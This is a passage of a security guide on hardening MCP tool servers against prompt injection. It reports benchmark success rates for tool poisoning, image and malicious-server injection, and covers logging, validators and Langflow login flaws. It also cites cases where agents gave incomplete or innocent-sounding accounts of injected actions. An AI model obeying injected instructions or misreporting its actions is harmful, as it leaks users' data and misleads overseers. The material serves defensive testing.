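Such filters can have bugs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) records that when several people shared one GitHub server over HTTP, Lockdown mode checked everyone's requests with the first user's credentials. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, this could let outsiders' text reach the model unfiltered.

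Human approval can catch what the other controls miss, because the user knows what they asked for, but many applications don't offer it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers. Only 37.2% had a step that stops a tool call until the user approves it, and 20.0% had neither such a step nor a way to restrict which tools or servers were active.

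These figures count applications, so a popular assistant counts the same as an obscure one. Nearly a third of the sample is developer tools and infrastructure. A language model classified most of the applications from their source code. An approval step counts even if the user can choose to always allow a tool, so the 37.2% figure doesn't measure how many calls people review.

Majeed and colleagues argue that approval matters more now because agents act more. They cite *How are AI agents used?* (2026), in which Stein found that action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein measured usage by package downloads and could not see whether anyone called the tools. Majeed and colleagues call this a shift to high-stakes tools, but Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing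 files. Much of the growth came from general tools for controlling a browser or computer, whose destinations are the hardest to restrict.

There is little evidence on how well approval works when it is available. In Croce and South's attack, Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before every call, including the one that sent the balance away. But one of the researchers approved the calls, so this doesn't show what an ordinary user would do. Invariant Labs says, without giving a figure, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. For *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people and identified fatigue with security alerts as one of the main problems. None of these studies measured how often users catch a harmful call.

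User approval probably works best when requests are rare and show the exact destination and the full text to be sent. If a host requires approval for every `read_mail` call, users learn to click through without reading the requests.

A server author can't make the host ask, but can keep the final step out of the agent's hands. The office server could save each message as a draft:

```python
@tool
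def send_message(channel: str, text: str, caller: Caller):
    """Draft a message for one of the company's chat channels."""
    caller.require_scope("chat:post")
    if channel not in CHANNELS:
        raise ToolError("Channel not permitted.")
    if len(text) > 2000:
        raise ToolError("Text too long.")
    drafts.save(caller.user_id, CHANNELS[channel], text)
    return "Draft saved. The user can send it from the chat app."
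```

The user sees the channel and the full text in the chat application and sends the message with one click. Unlike the allowlist, this would give the user a chance to notice the price offer before it reached #office. It requires a click for every message, and it fails if the same host also has a browser tool that lets the agent click the button itself. It also doesn't work for a nightly job, when nobody is there to click. For that, the company could let the server post directly to one fixed channel but read only a mail folder that everyone in the channel is already allowed to see.

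## Testing a server under combined attack

Suppose the careless office server is still running, and the confidential price offer turns up in #visitors. The user remembers asking only for a summary of message 4812, and that summary is in #office as expected. The chat system shows that the server's account posted the offer, but that account posts for everybody. The server kept no log (P5), so nobody can find out whose request led to the post, which mail contained the instruction, or what else the agent tried to send.

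The user could ask the agent what it did. In an early version of their study, Hao and Tan checked such accounts against the protocol traces of 19 attacked runs of an email workflow. The agent used a sink in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 its account differed from the trace in the same fairly minor way, describing the action without naming the tool. In one run it reported sending complete emails to an address at contoso.com. A reader would probably search the mail server's records, but the trace shows a Teams message. None of the agents denied an action or invented one.

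An agent can also report a call accurately and give a harmless reason for it. In a test by the security company Reco, a note in a customer database contained an instruction to look up another company's deals. Claude Fable 5 did so while preparing a follow-up message, and said it was checking for an existing deal so that the user wouldn't interfere with it. A user reading that explanation would have little reason to suspect an attack.

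Newer models give more honest accounts. Digital Applied (2026) quotes figures from Fable 5's system card, the developer's published report on the model's tests. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But an investigator who has only the summary can't tell whether it is honest.

### What to log, and what to leave out

A log that the server writes doesn't depend on the agent's account. For the attempt to post to #visitors, the repaired server could record this:

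```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:07Z",
  "call_id": "c-58213",
  "caller": "employee-118",
  "tool": "send_message",
  "channel": "#visitors",
  "text_length": 1840,
  "text_fingerprint": "hmac:9c1e04...",
  "recent_reads": ["mail/4812", "mail/4812/image-1", "mail/4811"],
  "outcome": "refused: channel not permitted"
}
```

The entry gives the full destination but replaces the text with its length and a keyed fingerprint. The company can compute a suspected document's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the entry, but this works only for exact copies.

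`recent_reads` lists what the server returned to this employee in the last few minutes, including images. The list can help trace where the text came from, but it doesn't prove the source. Only the host can record the complete sequence, because it handles the results from every server.

The server should also log refused calls, because repeated refusals for one unfamiliar channel may be the first sign of an attack. If the developer puts the logging line after `chat.post`, the server will log only the calls that went through.

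Some things must stay out of the log:

- Access tokens, passwords, cookies and login codes, which anyone who can read the log could use.
- Whole mails and images. With these, the log becomes a second copy of everybody's mailbox, often with more readers than the first.
- Arguments that nobody has reviewed. The model can put anything into a string, and in Invariant Labs' demonstration it put a private login key into one. The developer should choose which fields to log and cut values such as `channel` to a fixed length.

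Writing each log entry as JSON prevents an attacker from forging an entry by putting a line break in an argument. A stdio server must write its log to a file or to standard error, since standard output carries the protocol's messages.

Missing logs (P5) accounted for 13 of the 29 faults that Hao and Tan's analyser found in their three servers, more than any other pitfall. They wrote the servers carelessly on purpose, so the count doesn't estimate how common missing logs are elsewhere. It does show how the mistake multiplies when each tool needs its own logging line. A developer can avoid this by putting the logging in one wrapper that every tool call passes through.

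### Building a test

A log helps after a leak, but a developer can find the leak beforehand by attacking the server in a test environment, where the data is fake, so the trace can safely contain everything. Hao and Tan build each test in Pitfall Lab from a workflow, an attack family and a prompt, then use the trace and a validator to decide the result.

| Part | In a test of the office server |
|---|---|
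| Workflow | The user asks for a summary of message 4812. The mailbox holds a few invented messages, including the price offer. |
| Attack family | The instruction arrives in the mail's text, in an image, or through another server. |
| Prompt | The exact wording of the attack. |
| Trace | Every tool listing, call, argument and result, in order. |
| Validator | A program that checks the chat system for the price offer after the run. |

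The validator is short if the tester gives the price offer a number that appears nowhere else:

```python
def check(chat):
    leaked = [p for p in chat.posts if "48,317" in p.text]
    return {
        "attacker got it": any(p.channel == "#visitors" for p in leaked),
        "colleagues got it": any(p.channel != "#visitors" for p in leaked),
        "task done": any(p.channel == "#office" and "Friday" in p.text
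                         for p in chat.posts),
    }
```

The validation function does not check what the agent told the user. It does check the summary, because otherwise a server that refused every call would get a perfect score. If the server saves drafts, the function must search those too.

A validator detects only what its author wrote it to check for. Hao and Tan describe a run in which the agent posted the complete contents of several emails to a chat channel, and the validator reported no violation because the channel wasn't the attacker's. The second line of the result above is meant to catch that case. Matching a fixed string can still fail, because the model might write the number in another form, such as "48317" or "about 48 thousand".

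The trace shows how the data got out. Without it, a tester might blame an image for a leak that a careless description would have caused anyway. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that only the trace reveals, in which a malicious server returns an ordinary success message while it opens a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the machine.

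Birhan and colleagues use a language model to judge outcomes that depend on meaning, such as whether a paraphrase discloses a secret. When they scored six attacks both by fixed checks and by a judge, the two methods gave different success rates. A tester who changes the scoring method between two versions of a server therefore can't tell whether the server improved.

Models don't behave the same way every time, so a single run is weak evidence. Pitfall Lab's early version ran each case three times and took the majority result, which shows typical behaviour but underestimates the danger. An attack that works one time in five would succeed in most of the three runs only about one time in ten, yet the attacker needs only one success. Counting every run is better, but a tester would still need 299 independent runs without a successful attack to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below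 1%.

To test a rule that the code enforces, the tester can skip the model and call `send_message` directly with the attacker's channel. The server should refuse the call every time.

### What Pitfall Lab found

The full study covers three workflows. In the first, an agent reads an inbox and can send messages. In the second, an agent handles confidential documents, and in the third, an agent has access to a cryptocurrency wallet with test funds. The attacker tries to obtain the emails, get the documents written somewhere the attacker can read them, or trigger a payment.

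Hao and Tan wrote 12 attack templates and delivered them in three ways: as text in a tool's description, as output from a malicious server (which they call a puppet server), and as words in an image. Across four models, they tested 432 combinations and completed about six runs of each. The validators confirmed an attack in 31.9% of the 2,579 completed runs.

| Attack family | Success rate |
|---|---|
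| Tool poisoning | 22.6% |
| Malicious server | 34.5% |
| Image injection | 38.7% |

The attacks come from the same templates, so comparing attack families here is fairer than comparing them across separate studies. Images were the most effective route. Tool poisoning, the best-known of the three attacks, was the least effective, and a test suite that covered only tool poisoning would have missed most of the successful attacks.

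Surprisingly, compound prompts, which combine attack techniques, succeeded less often in the same study than single prompts did (27.3% of runs versus 36.5%). The overall rate is exactly halfway between the two, so each group must have had about 1,290 runs. A nine-point gap between groups that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for repeated templates.

A more elaborate attack probably succeeds less often because it gives the model more to get wrong. The model may have to notice an instruction, fetch a second message, rewrite the text and choose a new destination, and a mistake at any step can prevent the data from leaking. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 51% of the time. Longer instructions may also look more suspicious or contradict each other. The two success rates aren't enough to distinguish between these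 explanations.

### Chained attacks and alternative attacks

Combining attacks helps the attacker when any one of them is enough. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests combinations where one attack is enough and combinations where it is not, but calls them all mixed attacks. The table gives the average success rates from 2,000 attack cases run on ten models.

| Combination | Arrangement | Parts alone | Together |
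|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description, output posing as the user | Alternatives | 20.2%, 45.7% | 56.1% |
| Poisoned description, output posing as an error | Alternatives | 20.2%, 39.2% | 52.9% |
| Imitated tool name, then false error | Chain | 39.2% for the last step | 14.6% |
| Promotional description, then false error | Chain | 39.2% for the last step | 30.4% |
| Promotional description, then output posing as the user | Chain | 45.7% for the last step | 32.4% |
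| Promotional description, then a demand for extra data | Chain | 76.5% for the last step | 42.5% |
| Redirection to another tool, then a demand for extra data | Chain | 76.5% for the last step | 53.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixed attacks reinforce each other, but their figures support this only for the two combinations in which either text alone can get the model to do the harm. In the other five, the agent first has to pick the malicious tool or follow a redirection, and each of these combinations was less successful than its last step used alone. The same distinction would explain Pitfall Lab's results with compound prompts, if those prompts work mainly as chains of dependent steps.

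Pitfall Lab's three families are alternatives from an attacker's point of view. Assuming that the families succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.226) × (1 − 0.345) × (1 − 0.387) = 0.69

An attacker with all three routes might succeed about 69% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the best single route. The 69% figure is calculated rather than measured, since each of Hao and Tan's runs used only one family.

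Independence is a strong assumption. If the same models and templates fail whichever route the attacker takes, the extra routes add little, and the chance that at least one route works could stay as low as 38.7%. If each route works only where the others fail, the chance could be as high as 95.8%, the sum of the three rates. The published averages are not enough to narrow this range.

Other tests suggest that both patterns occur. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. A single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight attempts. Evidently, some situations resist the attack even when the attacker repeats it many times.

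Changing the kind of attack can work better than repeating it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) had models attack each other over several turns, with the attacker adjusting to the replies. In the expanded tests, Opus 4.6 gave up a session secret in 38 of 60 battles but accepted a forged claim of authority in 0 of 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the secret in 12 battles and accepted the forged claim in 47. An attacker who knows which model is running can choose the attack that is more likely to succeed against it.

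On average, the results for MSB's first pair of alternatives closely match what independence predicts, with 56.7% predicted and 56.1% observed. The agreement is partly luck, because individual models deviated in both directions. Claude 4 Sonnet should have failed 82% of the time if the two texts worked independently, but it failed only 66% of the time, no more often than with the poisoned description alone. GPT-5 failed slightly more often than predicted. Zhang and colleagues also supplied harmless tools in only some of these tests, which makes the comparison less exact.

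If the server's developer puts a working allowlist on `channel`, none of the three families can get the price offer into #visitors, no matter how many of them the attacker tries. The open port is a separate route and needs its own fix.

### Does the risk reach 92% with ten servers?

An often-repeated estimate applies similar reasoning to whole servers. *State of MCP security* (2025), by the security company Pynt, examined 281 popular MCP setups and found that 72% had a sensitive capability, 13% accepted input from untrusted sources and 9% met both conditions. It called the 9% fully exploitable and estimated that the risk rises to 36% with two servers, more than 50% with three and 92% with ten.

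*MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Pynt's researcher didn't disclose the formula. The published shares allow two simple calculations. One treats every server as an independent 9% risk. The other is more generous to Pynt's claim and counts a setup as risky if one server accepts untrusted input and the same server or another has a sensitive capability.

For *n* servers chosen at random, the second calculation is 1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ. It subtracts the setups with no untrusted input and those with no sensitive capability, then adds back the setups with neither because it subtracted them twice.

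| Servers | Pynt's estimate | Independent 9% risks | Traits combined across servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 75% |

Neither calculation reproduces Pynt's curve. The last column is also close to the maximum possible, because a risky setup needs at least one server with untrusted input, and a quarter of random sets of ten would have none. A constant 22% risk per server would come close to Pynt's figures for the larger setups, giving 39%, 53%, 71% and 92%, but it would put the risk for a single server at 22% instead of 9%. People don't choose servers at random, so a different method could give higher numbers, but Pynt would have to explain that method.

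The percentages also don't measure how often an attack works. The download page for Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* uses the label "high-risk", while Pynt's press release uses "exploitation risk". A server is high-risk if it has both traits, so the office server, which reads strangers' mail and posts messages, would count as high-risk before and after every repair. Pynt carried out some real attacks, including one in which a web scraper fetched hostile HTML that ended up in a shell. These attacks show that such combinations can be dangerous, but not how many of them are.

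The general warning is sound, because each new server can add a source or a sink. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measures the risk more directly, using a benchmark of 847 scenarios. Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time through MCP and 19.7% through other tool connections. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and the result depends on how the researchers set up the connections.

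### What counts as a successful attack

Pitfall Lab counts an attack as successful only if it causes a leak or an unauthorised action, but other benchmarks have looser or different rules. MSB checks the agent's workspace after the run, for instance to see whether private data has changed. This is solid evidence that an attack had an effect, but the effects vary in importance. MSB's most successful attack, at 76.5%, asks the agent for a parameter the tool doesn't need. The paper's example is the name of the language model, and few companies would treat its disclosure as seriously as the theft of a mailbox.

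*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) runs two checks on each trace, one for the user's task and one for the attack. In the paper's example, a user asks about shares in Johnson & Johnson and a poisoned tool changes the query to Tesla, so the user's task fails and the attack succeeds. Disruption of this kind is the goal in 46.5% of the 245 cases, so an attack can succeed without stealing anything. A developer worried about confidential data should look at the other cases separately.

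*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest definition of a successful attack, counting any violation of its formal rules for a secure system. It tested 17 attack types on Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and Cursor, with 15 attempts for each attack on each product it applied to. DNS rebinding and interception of network traffic succeeded every time on all three, but no model could have prevented them.

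Yang and colleagues count refusals and technical errors separately, which matters because an attack can fail without the model refusing it. Indirect prompt injection had a success rate of 0% on OpenAI's platform, but the refusal rate was also 0%. Under the benchmark's definitions, all 15 attempts must have ended in technical errors, so they don't show whether the model would have resisted.

| Benchmark | Evidence of success | Reported rates |
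|---|---|---|
| MSB | The attacker's goal appears in the workspace | 40.4% on average |
| MCP-SafetyBench | A detector finds the attack's effect in the trace, including disruption | 29.8% to 48.2%, depending on the model |
| MCPSecBench | Any violation of the formal rules | From 33.3% for client-side attacks on Claude Desktop to 100% for protocol attacks |

The success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 varies widely by benchmark. It is 42.5% in MCP-SafetyBench, 73.1% in COPEX and about 77% in MCPSecBench (averaged over the 16 attacks that applied). The benchmarks use different attacks, surrounding software and definitions of success, so a rate means little without those details.

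### Current models

Hao and Tan tested four models, all variants of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so their rates are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models resist injected instructions better in many tests. In the main comparison of *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite its low average, Opus 4.6 was still prone to giving up session secrets.

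Anthropic's system cards provide similar evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. For coding, Digital Applied reports an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Each test scenario allowed 200 attempts. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is about 56%. The earlier results for Opus 4.6 suggest that successes cluster in practice, so the actual figure is probably lower.

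*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, gives a less favourable reading of the same system card. It argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both readings can be right, because a model may improve in one setting and get worse in another, so coding results don't establish how an agent will behave with access to a mailbox. Reco's test with the customer database is closer to that case. Fable 5 followed the hidden instruction there despite an instruction in its system prompt to treat such notes as data. Reco describes only this one failure and gives no failure rate.

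Attacks succeeded much more often in COPEX, published in October 2026. Birhan and colleagues kept the tools, servers and agent program fixed and changed only the model. Across 25 types of attack, 44.3% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, 67.5% against GPT-5.5 and 81.6% against Grok 4.3. These figures include attacks on the client and the network that aren't visible to the model. For attacks that enter through tools and servers, the rates were 44.2%, 61.8% and 73.9%.

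A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. In COPEX, two small models with about three billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, had overall rates of 61.1% and 64.5%, both lower than GPT-5.5's. They may have failed to carry out some of the attacks because they are worse at using tools. In MSB, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the models best at their ordinary tasks were often the easiest to exploit.

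Better models help most against attacks that rely on persuasive wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using tools that web pages offer to agents. The newer models usually did better when the attack relied on the wording of a tool's description, and in one condition the average success rate of the attack fell from 35% to 17%. But the success rate stayed between 94% and 100% when the malicious tool only had to be present.

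A capable model that readily follows injected instructions is more useful for testing a server than the most resistant model available. The resistant model may never send the harmful call, so the test may not show how the server handles it.

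## Repairing a server and checking the repair

When a test ends with the price offer in #visitors, the trace shows how it got there, but the developer still has to decide what to change. Recording the finding as a broken rule, namely that the server posted to a channel outside the permitted three, helps the developer see that the function that posts needs checking, along with any other tool that posts, uploads or shares. A filter for the wording of the attacker's email would leave open other ways to break the rule.

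The rule can then become a permanent test:

```python
def test_send_message():
    for channel in ["#visitors", "#office-guests", " #office"]:
        with raises(ToolError):
            send_message(channel, "test", employee)
    assert chat.posts == []           # a refused call did nothing

    send_message("#office", "test", employee)
    assert len(chat.posts) == 1       # ordinary use still works
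```

The first `assert` catches a function that reports an error and posts anyway. The last two lines catch a repair that breaks the tool. The developer should run the test on the old code first, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the flaw.

### What 27 lines achieved

Hao and Tan hardened their three test servers by cleaning up the tool descriptions and adding checks and logs. This took an average of 27 new lines per server. Their static analyser, which examines code without running it, found 29 faults in the old versions, 16 of them high-severity, and none in the new ones.

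They also attacked both versions of each server, with less tidy results.

| Workflow | Lines added | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 32 | 33.3% | 0% |
| Crypto | 35 | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Documents | 15 | 8.3% | 25.0% |

The study reports 36 runs for each workflow. That probably means 36 runs of each version, because 8.3% of 18 runs would be 1.5 runs. If so, successful attacks on the document server rose from 3 to 9.

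Chance could explain the rise. If hardening had made no difference, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would still appear about one time in nine. The corresponding figure is about one in twenty for the crypto server and one in 6,000 for the email server, so only the email result is clear. These figures overstate the evidence if the runs reuse the same attack texts, because such runs aren't fully independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 8.3% to 25%, a tester would need nearly 80 independent runs of each version.

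The repair may also have changed how the agent behaved, the explanation Hao and Tan favour. A model treats a rewritten description as new instructions. It may use the export tool more readily once the description is shorter, or the old text may have happened to direct documents to a safe location. The study doesn't trace the nine successful attacks individually, so these are guesses.

Whatever caused the rise, in a quarter of the runs confidential text still reached a place the attacker could read. If the server's code had blocked every such destination, the model's behaviour would not have mattered. Either the hardened server still had a gap, or the documents left through another server in the test. The problem is worse on the crypto server, where half of the attacks still worked.

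### What a clean scan proves

The analyser looks only for the four pitfalls that can be detected without an execution trace: policy in descriptions (P1), permissive schemas (P2), missing logs (P5) and unvalidated inputs (P6). A clean result means only that the code no longer matches the analyser's patterns for these faults, and the checks may still be wrong. For example, if a colleague added #visitors to the office server's `CHANNELS` allowlist, the function would still compare its argument with the list, so a scan for missing checks would find nothing wrong.

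Hao and Tan wrote both the faulty servers and the analyser, so they knew which faults it would look for. The drop from 29 findings to none shows that they made the intended changes. A scan like this is most useful after the repair, for quickly catching a deleted check or a new tool that has no log.

The cost-effectiveness score shows why it is risky to rely on the scan alone. It divides the fall in the analyser's risk score by a figure that grows with the number of lines added. The risk score fell from its maximum of 10 to 0 for every server, so the ranking depends only on the number of lines added. The document server ranks first, although it is the one server where attacks became more successful after the repair.

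### A bill of materials for tools

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, which a company can search when one turns out to have a flaw. Hao and Tan's version for tool servers also records each tool's description and schema, its high-risk parameters, whether it is a source or a sink, and which checks and logs apply to it. For the office server, the entry for `send_message` would mark it as a sink and `channel` as high-risk.

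A second checker, which works from these records, reported 27 findings before hardening and 16 afterwards, whereas the code analyser reported none after the same repairs.

Many of the 16 may be false alarms. In an accuracy test with 24 cases, the checker correctly flagged all 12 real pitfalls but also flagged 9 of the 12 cases that had none. The usual summary of such results is the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right (precision) with the share of real faults found (recall):

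- The checker: 2 × 12 / (2 × 12 + 9) = 0.727
- Flagging every case without looking: 2 × 12 / (2 × 12 + 12) = 0.667

The checker is therefore only a little better than a program that flags every case. A developer who used it to decide what to review would skip 3 of the 24 cases.

The figures are even worse for checking repairs. Six server versions and four pitfalls make 24 cases, and the careless versions were built to contain all four pitfalls. The 12 clean cases are therefore probably the repaired ones, which would mean that the checker still flagged three quarters of the pitfalls after they were repaired.

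Hao and Tan compare the checker with a plain list of components and a list of schemas. Neither list detected anything, but this shows little about the checker's accuracy because its rules need fields that the lists leave out. The records are useful even without the checker, since a reviewer can compare them between releases.

### The residual-risk score

The same records feed a score for the risk that remains after a repair:

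residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a weighted sum of the sensitive things a server can do, such as reading private data or sending to an address. Control coverage is the fraction of that exposure to which some control applies. For the email server, the calculation is:

- Before: 14 × (1 − 0.25) = 14 × 0.75 = 10.5
- After: 14 × (1 − 0.70) = 14 × 0.30 = 4.2

Exposure stays at 14 because the repaired server still reads mail and sends messages. The formula sensibly doesn't reward developers for removing functions that users need or penalize them for keeping those functions under control.

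| Workflow | Exposure | Control coverage | Residual risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 14 → 14 | 0.250 → 0.700 | 10.50 → 4.20 | −60% |
| Documents | 18 → 18 | 0.125 → 0.700 | 15.75 → 5.40 | −66% |
| Crypto | 23 → 28 | 0.145 → 0.690 | 19.67 → 8.68 | −56% |

The document server had the largest proportional fall in its residual risk score, yet attacks on it succeeded three times as often. There were too few runs to prove the score wrong, but the results don't show that a lower score means fewer successful attacks.

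Hao and Tan set the weights by hand and acknowledge that they still need to be calibrated against test results. A score of 4.2 is therefore not a probability, and different weights would change it even if the server stayed the same. Logging counts as a control, although it doesn't stop messages. The crypto server's exposure rose partly because its high-impact functions are more explicit in the new version, so better documentation made the server look riskier. If exposure had stayed at 23, the final score would have been 7.13 instead of 8.68.

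Averaging also hides individual gaps that an attacker could exploit. A server with 70% coverage may have its one dangerous parameter in the uncovered 30%. The score can help a developer compare two versions of the same server under the same weights, but it does not show whether a server is safe enough to release.

### Repairs in real projects

Maintainers had repaired 41 of the 53 reported flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. These real repairs were larger, modifying an average of 203.6 lines in 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. Maintainers replaced the unsafe implementation with a safer one in 19 cases, sanitised the input in 17, removed the feature in three, and isolated it in two.

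Four of the 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable. A weak patch can leave a flaw open, as Markdownify's did by failing to recognise some internal addresses. Another 12 flaws had no repair, so 16 of the 53 (30%) were still open when the researchers stopped collecting data.

Repairs arrived 37.3 days after public disclosure on average. During that time, attackers could read about the flaw while users had no repair to install. The unrepaired flaws had been public for 92.3 days on average when data collection ended, so the eventual delay will be longer. Maintainers had replied to the report in nine of the 12 unrepaired cases, so they weren't generally indifferent.

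Comparing 27 lines with 203.6 somewhat overstates the difference. Hao and Tan count added lines without comments, while Shi and colleagues count modified lines. A few very large changes can raise an average, and a maintainer's commit may include tests or unrelated work.

Even so, benchmark servers are easier to fix. The developers who built them planted the faults and know where they are, whereas a maintainer starts from one reported attack and has to find every other route to the same operation. A benchmark server is also small and has no users who depend on its old behaviour. When a real project restricts a tool that used to accept any path or address, it may break some users' work, and the maintainer may have to add settings, migration steps and documentation. Many real flaws are also of a different kind, and fixing them takes more than the few lines needed to add an allowlist. For example,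 a maintainer may have to remove the shell from a program that builds commands in a dozen places.

Shi and colleagues cite the effort of repairing servers and the repairs that failed as reasons to use their warnings in tool descriptions, but 37 of the 41 repairs closed the flaw.

### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, can offer its workflows as tools over MCP. On 2 July 2026, IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) disclosed that a Langflow login endpoint gave a superuser token, valid for 365 days, to anyone who could reach it. No password was needed because automatic login was on by default. Loose rules about requests from other websites could also have let a malicious page steal a token from a visitor. IBM advised users to upgrade to version 1.10.1.

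On 28 October, IBM announced four more flaws. It rated two of them 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and attackers could exploit those two without an account. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that IBM describes one of the four as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". IBM doesn't identify the earlier repair, but it is probably the one from July. Automatic login was still on by default in version 1.12.8, released on 22 October, and still made every visitor a superuser. Version 1.13.0, released the same day, turned it off by default.

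A simple test might have caught this. Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools, now has a module that connects to Langflow's MCP address without credentials and requests the list of tools. Its author lists versions up to 1.11.4 as affected, so the request apparently still worked after the July repair. According to IBM, another of the October flaws let an attacker run code on the server through the tool-listing step.

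Two other Langflow repairs failed in ways that a developer can learn from:

- IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes a function that decides which MCP callers need a key. Its list of modes requiring one left out the default mode, "none". With a component called MCP Composer switched on, the server treated callers without credentials as the superuser. IBM calls this an incomplete fix of an earlier repair too.
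- Up to version 1.10.1, switching automatic login off was supposed to remove a built-in superuser account with a publicly known password. As *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* explains, the removal failed if the account had ever logged in, and automatic login did that in normal use. A test on a fresh installation could therefore pass while servers that people had been using stayed open.

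Users could also pick the wrong upgrade, because version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0 but still has the October flaws. Anyone who installs only minor updates within the 1.12 series remains exposed. Upgrading also doesn't invalidate stolen keys. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) advises owners whose server was open to the internet to treat the keys stored on it as compromised and replace them. The same caution applies to the 365-day tokens, since IBM's July bulletin doesn't mention revoking those already issued.

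As of early November, KIberblick knew of no attacks using the new flaws, although the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities already listed six older Langflow flaws. Langflow needed further repair after version 1.13.0. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) dates another flaw to 3 December. It lets a logged-in attacker reach data they have no right to, because user storage and workflow storage can collide.

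### A routine for every update

A developer can reuse the same checks for each release, whether the change is in the server's own code, its developer kit or another dependency:

1. **Compare the tool lists.** Save what `tools/list` returns and compare it with the previous release, word for word. The developer should be able to explain every new tool, changed description and loosened schema. Hao and Tan propose comparing their bills of materials in the same way, which also shows whether a check or a log has disappeared.
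2. **Call the functions directly.** Run the tests for every rule the code enforces, including those from past repairs. A single failure is enough to stop the release.
3. **Start from the outside, without credentials.** Try to list and call tools on a new installation with default settings, then on an upgraded copy of one that people have used. If the server offers a setting that is meant to close access, switch it on and try again.
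4. **Repeat the attacks with an agent.** Use the same model, prompts, scoring and number of runs for the old and new versions, and include ordinary tasks.
5. **Read the trace of every attack that succeeds**, even if the overall rate has fallen. It may show a path that no rule covers yet.
6. **Clean up after an access flaw.** Revoke tokens, replace exposed keys, remove default accounts and search the logs for earlier use of the flaw. The release notes should name the first safe version, and any newer-looking release that isn't safe.

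Step 4 is necessary when a tool description changes, even if the code does not, because the new description may alter which tool the model chooses and what it puts in the arguments. Step 4 is also necessary when a new model is used with the same server. In both cases the direct tests will give the same results as before, and only the runs with an agent can reveal a difference.

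## How often the mistakes occur

Published estimates of the share of tool servers with security problems range from a few percent to nearly all.

Estimates can differ widely even when the methods sound alike. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, scanned the source code of fairly popular servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, did much the same and found weaknesses in 86.0%. The scanners probably checked for different things, since the share of flawed servers is unlikely to have risen twelvefold in the ten months between the two samples.

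### What the studies counted

Research on this topic uses "server" to mean several things, including an entry in a registry. The official MCP Registry had 64,935 entries on 15 November 2026, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. An entry may duplicate another, or lead to a deleted project or an experiment that nobody runs. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 8,401 valid projects from six markets and classed over half as low-value or abandoned.

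Some studies count repositories. A scanner can read a repository's code but can't tell from it whether the server runs on a laptop, on the open internet or not at all. Other studies count live servers, which are known to be running but may be tests that disappear within days. Others count tools or findings, and one server can have dozens of either.

The results also depend on how the researchers chose their sample and whether a person checked the findings. Four other large studies made different choices:

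- Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, started from registry listings.
- TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* (June 2026), from the research arm of the security company Trend Micro, combined an AI-driven code review with data from server directories.
- Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, built MCPZoo, a collection of servers that they could run, and used it to test the scanners themselves.
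- Padilla probed live servers over the internet.

| Study | What it counted | How it chose them | Result | What a person checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
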